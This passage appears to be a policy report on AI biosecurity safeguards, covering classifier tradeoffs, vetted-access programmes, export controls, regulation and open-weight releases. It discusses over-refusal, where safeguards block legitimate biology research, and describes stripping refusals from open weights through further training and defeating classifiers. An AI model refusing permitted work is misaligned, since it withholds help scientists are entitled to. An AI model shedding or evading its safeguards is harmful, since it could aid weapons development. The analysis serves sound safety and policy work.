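A cheaper process makes existing research easier, and a protein that attaches to its target may still be unsafe or fail in patients, so neither result is a medicine. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that much of the work of speeding up drug development is more about policy and operations than science. Faster design therefore shortens only one part of a long process, but safeguards directly affect that part. Anthropic got its results with a combination of Mythos and Opus models, and at the time its most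 capable public model blocked research tasks of this kind.

### Delayed medicine and rare catastrophe

Critics of strict safeguards argue that delaying a medicine also causes harm. In their view, the deaths of people waiting for a treatment matter as much as deaths from an attack, even though nobody can name these people or trace their deaths to a refusal. Legitimate scientists also vastly outnumber attackers, so even a small loss for each scientist adds up. Owens similarly argued that RAND's proposal to restrict some biological data could slow scientific progress.

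Anthropic defends its launch decision by arguing that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. It also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people in fields with no such danger. Another argument for starting with a strict classifier is that a developer can relax it later, as Anthropic did after two months, but can't reverse an epidemic. On this view, a small reduction in the chance of a very large disaster can justify many minor losses.

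Both arguments are sound, and the balance between them depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose that safeguards reduce the annual chance of an epidemic by one in a thousand, and that the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, the average Righetti assumed. The safeguards would then save an average of 2,500 lives a year. But if strict safeguards also delayed one medicine by three months every year, and each of those medicines would save 10,000 lives a year, the delays would lead to 2,500 deaths a year and cancel the benefit.

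A three-month delay is probably too pessimistic for a system like Fable 5's, because researchers can still use a strong model and early design is only a small part of developing a drug. But one in a thousand may be too optimistic about the safeguards, since it is nearly all of Righetti's starting estimate of the annual risk, although only about a tenth of the risk in his AI scenario. Attackers may also be able to use other models. SecureBio estimates that the best hosted models are only about four months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and none of the open-weight models in BioTIER refused even half of the dangerous questions. If a permissive model is nearly as capable as the leading one, strict safeguards on the leading one mostly delay attackers by a few months, which is useful if governments and DNA suppliers use the time to improve other defences.

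The case for strict safeguards is therefore stronger for help that only the leading models can give than for routine work that many models can already do. Anthropic's decision to move health and teaching questions out of the restricted category fits this reasoning. Drug design is harder to classify because it is the work scientists most want the best model for, and it uses some of the same skills as designing a weapon.

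Developers can reduce the conflict by exempting affected laboratories from some safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers several Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. OpenAI went further with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it trained to answer sophisticated biology questions from approved organisations. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but no classifier blocks its answers in real time. Approved scientists should therefore see few false alarms, but the model would also be easier to misuse for an attacker who got through the approval process.

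## Deciding who may use the model

Governments and journals tried to keep dangerous knowledge to the right people long before language models existed. In 2011, two teams of virologists altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, submitted his paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted his to Nature. The US government, which had helped fund the research, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers.

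In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Officials hoped to give those details privately to scientists and health agencies that had a good reason to see them. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so. Both papers were published by the end of June.

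The board changed its mind for several reasons. The revised papers made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. Health agencies could use the results to watch for similar changes in wild viruses. Countries where H5N1 was circulating supplied the samples researchers depended on, and they might have stopped if they couldn't see the results. Officials had found no practical way to share the details with only selected people, partly because of American laws on exports and public records. Participants in a February meeting at the World Health Organization had also concluded that publishing in full after a delay was better than publishing with parts removed.

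The reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong, since the board reviewed different papers the second time and one of its options was no longer available. One member, Michael Osterholm, also complained that the government had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. The board had to choose between full publication, which nobody could undo, and a redacted paper that would have been much less useful to health agencies. The developer of a hosted model has more options, because it can give different people different amounts of help and change those amounts later.

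### Four forms of hosted release

A developer can offer a hosted model to everyone, to everyone with some subjects restricted, only to people and institutions it has checked, or only to its own staff. Each choice requires a different kind of evidence.

| Form of release | What the developer needs to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General access | The model gives little dangerous help even with its refusals off | Claude Sonnet 4 |
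| General access with restrictions | The safeguards withstand determined attempts to get past them | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 |
| Vetted access | The checks keep out attackers, and monitoring catches those who get in | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-Rosalind |
| Internal use only | Outsiders can't steal the weights, and staff can't misuse the model unnoticed | A new model during testing |

The most useful evidence for allowing general access is a low score from a serious attempt to bring out the model's abilities. Such scores are now rare for leading models.

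General access with restrictions has become the usual way to release leading models. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in 2026, it treated all three models as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. If every model at that level required vetting, OpenAI could not have offered any of the three to ordinary customers. The case for general access therefore depends on the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, the largest of the three, occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers when the filters outside the model were off, so training a model to refuse was apparently not enough by itself.

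Vetted access makes sense when the same abilities are valuable to scientists and dangerous in general use, and no classifier can tell the two uses apart. Restricting the model to internal use would be the cautious choice if it had crossed the CB-2 or Critical threshold and nobody yet knew how to contain it. This option limits the benefit to science the most, since no outside laboratory benefits. Some risk also remains, because an employee might misuse the model, and a thief who copies the weights gets it without its outer safeguards.

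### When a developer can't rule out danger

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released with the stronger protections its policy required for dangerous biological and chemical abilities. Before the release in May 2025, Anthropic ran planning trials, specialist reviews, long virology tasks and tests of whether the model could help someone get past DNA screening. The results did not settle whether the model had reached the threshold for these protections. Because Anthropic could not rule this out, it added classifiers against weapons-related requests and tighter security for the weights. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day with its ordinary protections.

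This reverses the usual burden of proof. A scientist who runs a small trial and gets an unclear result normally reports no effect, but Anthropic treated an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold. The choice is reasonable if the safeguards cost much less than the harm they might prevent. Suppose that $p$ is the chance that the model really is dangerous, $B$ is the benefit of the safeguards if it is, and $C$ is their cost whether it is or not. The safeguards are worth having when

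$$pB > C$$

If the chance of danger is one in five, the benefit has to be more than five times the cost $C$. The 2025 classifiers refused less than an additional half a percent of traffic, so $C$ was small for most customers.

OpenAI reached a similar decision in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It was the company's first model to get this classification. OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-5 a few weeks later. The company admitted, in a statement preserved by ConductAtlas, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach".

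A precautionary label becomes less informative as models improve. If a company gives the same label to a model that might be just over the threshold and to one far past it, outsiders can't tell from the label how the risk has changed. By the time of GPT-5.6, even OpenAI's cheapest new model was labelled High. It had become more useful to ask how close each model was to the next threshold, but companies applied the same precaution less readily at that threshold.

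### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June 2026, but it was less sure of this judgement than it had been for earlier models. Under the rule it had used for Opus 4, an unclear result might have put the model above the threshold. Anthropic still added protections against novel weapons, so the change in reasoning made less practical difference than it might have. However, when a company adds protections without declaring that its model poses the danger, outsiders can't be sure which ones it would feel free to remove.

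The public Fable 5 and the vetted-access Mythos 5 have the same weights, so Anthropic could apply some test results to both, including its finding of a low level of misaligned behaviour such as deception. It can also move a customer from one to the other without training a new model.

Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's capabilities, so a person who defeats Fable's classifiers gets full access to them. Training a separate, weaker model for the public would remove that risk, but that model would be less capable in every subject, including programming and history.

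Within days of the launch, the US government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and governments have traditionally used them for goods such as weapons parts and advanced machinery. The 12 June order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

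The government was concerned about the models' cybersecurity safeguards, not biology, but the episode is still good evidence of how access rules work in practice. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 with the government's approval.

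Anthropic could withdraw the hosted models almost immediately, but an access rule is useful only if the developer can tell who it applies to. The company could exclude foreigners only by excluding its American customers too. Fouchier faced the same kind of law in 2012, when the Dutch government insisted that he get an export licence before sending his revised paper to an American journal. He objected at first but got the licence that April.

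### The judgements on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, was still below CB-2. It reasoned that the limiting factor in developing a novel weapon is rare expert talent, and that the model could not replace that talent. Anthropic said it held this judgement "with some uncertainty". It limited direct access to vetted users and kept the existing biological safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.1.

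The history of weapons programmes supports the first part of the argument. The second part depends on Anthropic's own trials, which gave mixed results. Specialists caught serious errors in the model's plans but gave their teams only a small advantage in the crop disease exercise.

The outside reviewers who agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2 also found a possible fault in one of the automated tests, which compares a model with human experts at working out and designing RNA sequences. The people had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the public price of Fable 5.1. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing, so the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 could do.

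Cost is an imperfect way to compare a person with a model, and a fair test needn't give them equal budgets in dollars. The criticism is stronger as a point about attackers, because a well-funded team is unlikely to stop at $50, and a test with that limit doesn't measure what such a team could get. Anthropic could answer the objection fairly cheaply by running the test with several budgets and publishing how the score changes.

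The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological weapons risks, although it had given outsiders a nearly final version to assess other risks, such as its ability to act on its own. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the published evidence, but they couldn't check the unpublished trial records behind it. They proposed that an outside assessor see all of the data, ask follow-up questions, and publish a conclusion without the sensitive details. SecureBio had already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports. The proposal seems sound, since the reason for withholding the details from the public doesn't apply to an assessor with the right clearance.

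OpenAI has used outside testers for biology but gave them little time. SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters off. The model scored higher than the human experts on all of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and its results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive. A week is long enough to run question sets but far too short for a trial in which people use the model to plan or carry out a project.

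In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2, and again released one model in two forms. Anthropic's published benchmarks suggest a moderate improvement over Mythos 5.1. On a 24-hour protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. These scores are only weak evidence about CB-2, because designing a protein that binds to a target is far from designing a weapon. They do show that two models can be close in ability while Anthropic offers them to very different groups of people. Much of what a vetted scientist gains therefore comes from having fewer restrictions.

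The restrictions seem to hinder mainly people who work in the restricted subjects and to have little effect on other scientists. The same page reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research by AI agents. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

### GPT-Rosalind and the checking of institutions

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5, from June 2026, depends more on customer vetting than almost any other model does. OpenAI made it by further training GPT-5.5, its general model, on data about beneficial biology. It met the threshold for High but not for Critical. Because the model is trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, OpenAI calls its customer checks the primary safeguard.

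The extra training made the model better at ordinary research. On a private test of predicting how changes to a laboratory protocol affect the outcome, it scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not train it specifically on virology or on making biological threats, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on virology troubleshooting. This choice of training data is a safeguard that still works if every check on the customers fails. But GPT-5.5 already beat human experts on virology questions, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 kept most of that ability while losing many of the refusals.

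Before approving an organisation, OpenAI looks at its mission, its planned use, its oversight of research, and whether it can control who uses the model. It also checks that companies are genuine and screens them for legal compliance. Approved customers must give access only to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders. After approval, OpenAI watches for signs of weapons work or use that doesn't match the approved purpose, and it can ask questions, narrow access or end it. It uses automated classifiers as part of this monitoring, but only to flag possible misuse for review.

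Without real-time blocking, a dangerous answer may reach the user before anyone reviews it. Monitoring can still identify the person responsible and stop a long project, because an attacker would probably need help many times over weeks. Monitoring is much less useful against someone who needs a single answer. OpenAI also says that the review process depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information the company can see, so the protection may vary by customer.

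The system card does not report how reliably the model refuses requests for help with weapons. Refusal also depends on the model recognising malice, and an attacker inside a respectable institute could describe the work as vaccine research. Refusals are therefore most useful against requests that are careless or openly malicious.

The main argument for vetting is that it greatly reduces the number of people with access. Righetti's estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose that 30,000 of the 150,000 biology PhDs in his table get a model like this one, and that it doubles their chance of making a known virus from 20% to 40%. Suppose also that they are as likely as other PhDs to attempt an attack (0.3 per million each year) and have the same 65% chance of overcoming the practical obstacles. The expected number of attacks a year then rises by

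$$30{,}000 \times \frac{0.3}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 0.20 \times 0.65 \approx 0.0012$$

In Righetti's main scenario, where the model helps everyone, the number rises by about 0.048, or 40 times as much as with vetting. Vetting reduces the added risk this much even if it does nothing to identify people with bad intentions, because so few people get access.

The calculation leaves out stolen accounts and assumes that an unapproved attacker can't get similar help from another model. Checks on institutions also might not stop an insider. The biodefence scientist whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters worked at the kind of institution that OpenAI wants to approve. Customers' duty to limit access within their own organisations is therefore as important as OpenAI's initial check on them, and OpenAI has to rely on them to carry it out.

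OpenAI has since split access into two tiers, according to its late-2026 help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It uses the existing 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier covers the most advanced biological work and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation in the Discovery tier needs a further review to join the Research tier. This is better than a single yes-or-no decision, because a laboratory that only needs help reading papers doesn't have to receive the most permissive model.

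### Who is left out

At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply for GPT-Rosalind, and early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI has since accepted applications from other countries, and its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories in October 2026. The academic plan is only for laboratories at American universities, so universities elsewhere have to apply as institutions with a commercial agreement. Laboratories on the academic plan can't connect the model to their own software, though approved companies can.

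The conditions for access favour large organisations even when they don't mention size. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of OpenAI's separate vetting programme for biologists who want to use its general models. Applicants must prove their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. OpenAI also asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and, unless they are government bodies that can't legally agree to this, cover OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to claims from others. A drug company already has staff for all of this. In a laboratory of four people, the person responsible for insider threats would probably be the head, who might also be the person most able to misuse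 the model.

The schemes offer little to independent researchers and community laboratories, which have no institution to vouch for them. Collaboration is difficult too. GPT-Rosalind's terms cover internal work by authorised staff and forbid customers from making the model available to outsiders, so an approved institute can't share it with an unapproved partner on the same project.

Anthropic's restrictions particularly affected biologists and chemists. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to principal investigators at academic and non-profit institutions around the world and to their lab members. Biologists and chemists could use only the less capable Opus models for their professional work, while physicists could use Fable. Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos models and had enrolled only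 the first participants. By November, life scientists could apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, but the company had not said how many it had accepted or turned down.

Governments also have unequal access. OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to selected American and allied government partners that work on public health and biodefence. If an outbreak began in a country that is not a US ally, its health agency would have weaker tools than agencies far from the first cases. The H5N1 board had a similar concern in 2012 about losing the cooperation of the countries that had the virus.

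Excluded scientists can still use OpenAI's life sciences plugin, which is open to anyone and connects the company's general models to more than 50 scientific tools and databases. If the private protocol test is a fair guide, these models are about seven percentage points less accurate on laboratory problems, and they may also refuse some questions. The difference may be small for a group that analyses existing data but large for one that designs proteins every day. To show the extent of exclusion, developers could publish how many applicants they reject, by country and type of institution, and how long the others wait. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether vetting mostly excludes dangerous applicants or small laboratories.

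### Who decides

Companies mostly decide who may use their models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, approved the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 after finding that they sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The system card does not include information on whether any member disagreed. By contrast, the public knows that six members of the H5N1 board voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, which indicates how close the decision was. A company could give outsiders similar information at almost no risk by publishing the range of opinion inside its safety group.

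Companies know their models best and can act quickly, but they also earn money from releasing them. The law now limits their freedom somewhat, mainly by requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

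Under the Californian law, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law doesn't require a licence, set a level of danger at which a developer must stop, or determine who may use a model. The penalty gives a company's definitions some legal weight, so when Anthropic replaced "or" with "and" in its definition of CB-1, it may have changed what the state could hold it to. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 against its voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework that it wrote for the law. A developer may revise its framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

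The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have had to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties and names chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess. It also generally calls for qualified outside evaluators to take part, something the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 thought was missing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaching these duties. It can also require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but they don't need its approval before releasing one.

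The United States has no equivalent federal law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers that released a model without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal bill to override many of them. The order can't override California's law by itself, but a federal statute could.

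The export controls of June 2026 were much stronger than any of these disclosure rules, and the government imposed them without a new law. Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of such controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A developer could do that more easily with vetted access than with a public model used by millions of people, because a developer that vets its customers already knows who they are.

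## Deciding whether to publish the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies on their own computers. The developer can't apply vetting, classifiers or monitoring to those copies, correct faults in them or take them back. Meta could not recall the downloaded copies of Galactica, for example, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June 2026.

Further training can remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one of OpenAI's models to refuse almost no unsafe requests while preserving its other abilities. A developer therefore has to judge a downloadable model by what it could do for someone who has removed its refusals.

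Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. This is a reason to host the model first, which leaves the option of publishing later, and to wait for slower evidence, such as a laboratory trial, before publishing. In the meantime, though, people who need the weights go without them.

### Arguments for and against openness

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, clearly explains the case for and against publishing weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). People can run an open-weight model privately, so a hospital could use one without sending patient records to an AI company. They can also adapt it to a particular task, pay only for the computing, and keep a version that no company can change or withdraw.

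Publishing the weights makes results easier to reproduce. A hosted model can change within weeks while its name stays the same, so a result obtained from it may be impossible to repeat a year later, whereas anyone can rerun an experiment on saved weights. Publishing the weights also helps outsiders scrutinize the model. With a hosted model, they can only send questions and study the answers, and AISI notes that certain kinds of safety research require the weights themselves.

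Price matters most to poorer laboratories. In AISI's tests, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. With two Chinese open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro). These costs are based on what the developers charge for hosting their own models. A laboratory that wanted to keep its data private would need its own hardware, which is expensive for models of this size.

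Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies. A laboratory with a downloaded model could have kept working during the nearly three weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable, and a community laboratory that no vetting scheme accepts can still download a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists transparency, research and a wider distribution of power among the benefits of open models.

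The argument against publishing the weights is that publication cannot be undone. AISI points out that the developer can never again detect misuse of the model, improve its safeguards, control access to it or withdraw it. AISI says that if the model has dangerous abilities, this creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Both arguments can be right, because they mostly apply to models of different strength. Scrutiny, reproducibility and low cost are valuable even in a model a year behind the best, while the danger grows with the model's abilities. Few people object to publishing a weak model, so the hard question is how capable a model can be before its developer should keep the weights private.

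### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought these refusal rates missed the main danger, that attackers could alter the model. They therefore made the larger model as dangerous as they could, tested that version and kept it private.

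OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, OpenAI removed the model's refusals, trained the model further on biology and let it search the web. According to the model card, OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to High, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

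To judge whether the altered model reached High, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, which OpenAI had placed below that level. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High.

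The team compared gpt-oss with three other open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, all from Chinese developers. On most tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both the altered and unaltered versions of gpt-oss did significantly better than the other models. This result matters more than a single test normally would, because so much depends on recovering from failed experiments. On SecureBio's tests, the altered version scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. OpenAI judged that the release might slightly increase the danger in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier.

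### What the comparison leaves out

OpenAI altered gpt-oss but not the rival models, so it compared gpt-oss at its worst with the others as released. This probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. A fairer test would probably have strengthened the case for publishing, so the bias was toward caution.

The comparison with o3 is less cautious. OpenAI rated o3 below High, but o3 had already outperformed most virologists on the VCT. OpenAI had also classified ChatGPT agent as High only weeks before the gpt-oss release, so a model roughly level with o3 might have been close to the High threshold. Equal scores also don't mean equal risk, because OpenAI could monitor and ban o3's users.

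The test also measured only what OpenAI could do with the model in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so someone else might get more out of the same weights. When better methods appear, the developer of a hosted model can repeat the test and tighten the safeguards if necessary, but OpenAI can't tighten safeguards on copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

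Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already public, is the right measure of one release's effect, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. For example, a model might become dangerous at a score of 100 when the best open model scores 60. If developers publish any model that scores up to three points higher than the best open one, the fourteenth release in a row could score 102.

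Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical without any single large step, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did this by requiring gpt-oss to stay below High. A fixed ceiling of this kind would stop the fourteenth release in the example.

But a ceiling binds only the developers that adopt it. Once somebody publishes a model above the ceiling, every other developer can argue that holding back would sacrifice the benefits of openness and prevent little harm. That argument is fairly strong for a model no better than the one already public, but weaker for a somewhat better model, because releasing it would raise the baseline again.

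### Removing hazardous material before training

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might try to keep the model from learning dangerous facts at all. OpenAI partly tried this with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous biological text and roughly halving the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and then compared the two. In biology, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no clear effect.

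To keep a model from learning something, a developer probably has to remove nearly every mention of it from the training data. Galactica usually gave correct references for papers that its training data mentioned hundreds of times, and removing half of those mentions would still leave plenty.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full text collection and the others on the same collection after a filter had removed documents related to biological threats.

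The filter first searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main collection. A small classifier then identifies which of the rest are really about the unwanted subjects. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase.

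The team measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. In a harder version with 1,076 questions, the model couldn't see the choices side by side. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on this version, and the team found no loss in knowledge unrelated to biology.

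The filtered models also resisted relearning much of the removed material when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of similar text. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the older methods.

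The filtered models did much better when the prompt supplied the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one then answered well. Adding a second method, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, made the filtered models worse at using the summaries, but no combination the team tried resisted every attack.

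O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper for the model could also read it himself, so the model may add little. That is true of an expert, but a beginner may need help understanding the paper, and a filtered model could still give some. It couldn't easily tell him which paper to look for, though, so filtering seems most useful against what Bostrom called attention hazards.

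The same weakness could be an advantage in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model without the hazardous facts and connect it to a database of them only for trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory. Someone who got past the public version's refusals would then be using a model that lacked those facts. This restriction wouldn't work with open weights, because nobody controls what users connect the model to.

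These results may not fully carry over to stronger models. The team's models were small and, by design, less capable than other open models of their size, and the tests covered factual knowledge more than planning or troubleshooting. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot and that continuing the training would cost an attacker little. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the research collection they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

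Filtering also makes a model less useful to honest biologists. A filter that removes one document in twelve, chosen by words such as "pathogen", will remove a lot of legitimate microbiology, and tests of general knowledge are unlikely to reveal the loss of knowledge that virologists need. The two-stage version is more selective. In the final phase of training, it removed 4.96% of the documents, about half as many as the word search alone.

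### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, is a test of the same idea outside language. It learned from about 9 trillion units of DNA by predicting the next one in a sequence, as a language model does with tokens. Biologists can use it to predict whether a genetic change is likely to be harmful. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that can infect human cells out of the training data, which made the model weaker on human viruses.

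Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this exclusion would survive further training and found that it was easy to undo in part. After training on some of the excluded viruses, the model soon predicted the sequences of their close relatives about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. It did much less well with more distant relatives, improving only modestly in one test and not significantly in another.

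The model also recovered some of its ability to predict the effects of mutations. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. This closed most of the gap with a comparable model whose developers had removed no data, but 0.16 is still a weak correlation. Wei and colleagues also found that the published model already contained some relevant information despite the exclusion, presumably because viruses share biological patterns with the organisms Evo 2 was trained on.

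Filtering held up better in *Deep Ignorance* than in Evo 2, but the studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* asked for specific facts, while Wei and colleagues tested Evo 2 on general patterns, which a model can often infer from similar examples. Excluding data from Evo 2's training made misuse harder but didn't prevent it.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, think the risk from Evo 2 is low even without the exclusion, because other public models already perform better. This is again an argument from marginal risk, and it depends on how carefully developers assessed those other models. Righetti and colleagues report that developers ran safety tests for fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases.

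Some developers keep the weights and data of their biological design tools private and offer the tools through a website. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes this as a middle way between open and closed release. It also warns that limited access may leave outsiders knowing less about what such models can do.

### How far behind the open models are

A developer's decision depends partly on what others have already published. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the number of months between the release of an open model and the release of the first closed model to reach the same score. A short lag means that abilities companies now keep behind safeguards will soon be available without them.

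The leading open models of 2026 are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Beijing company Z.ai published it in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate, which concerns the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

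| Assessor and date | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas combined | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | Overall index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
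| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

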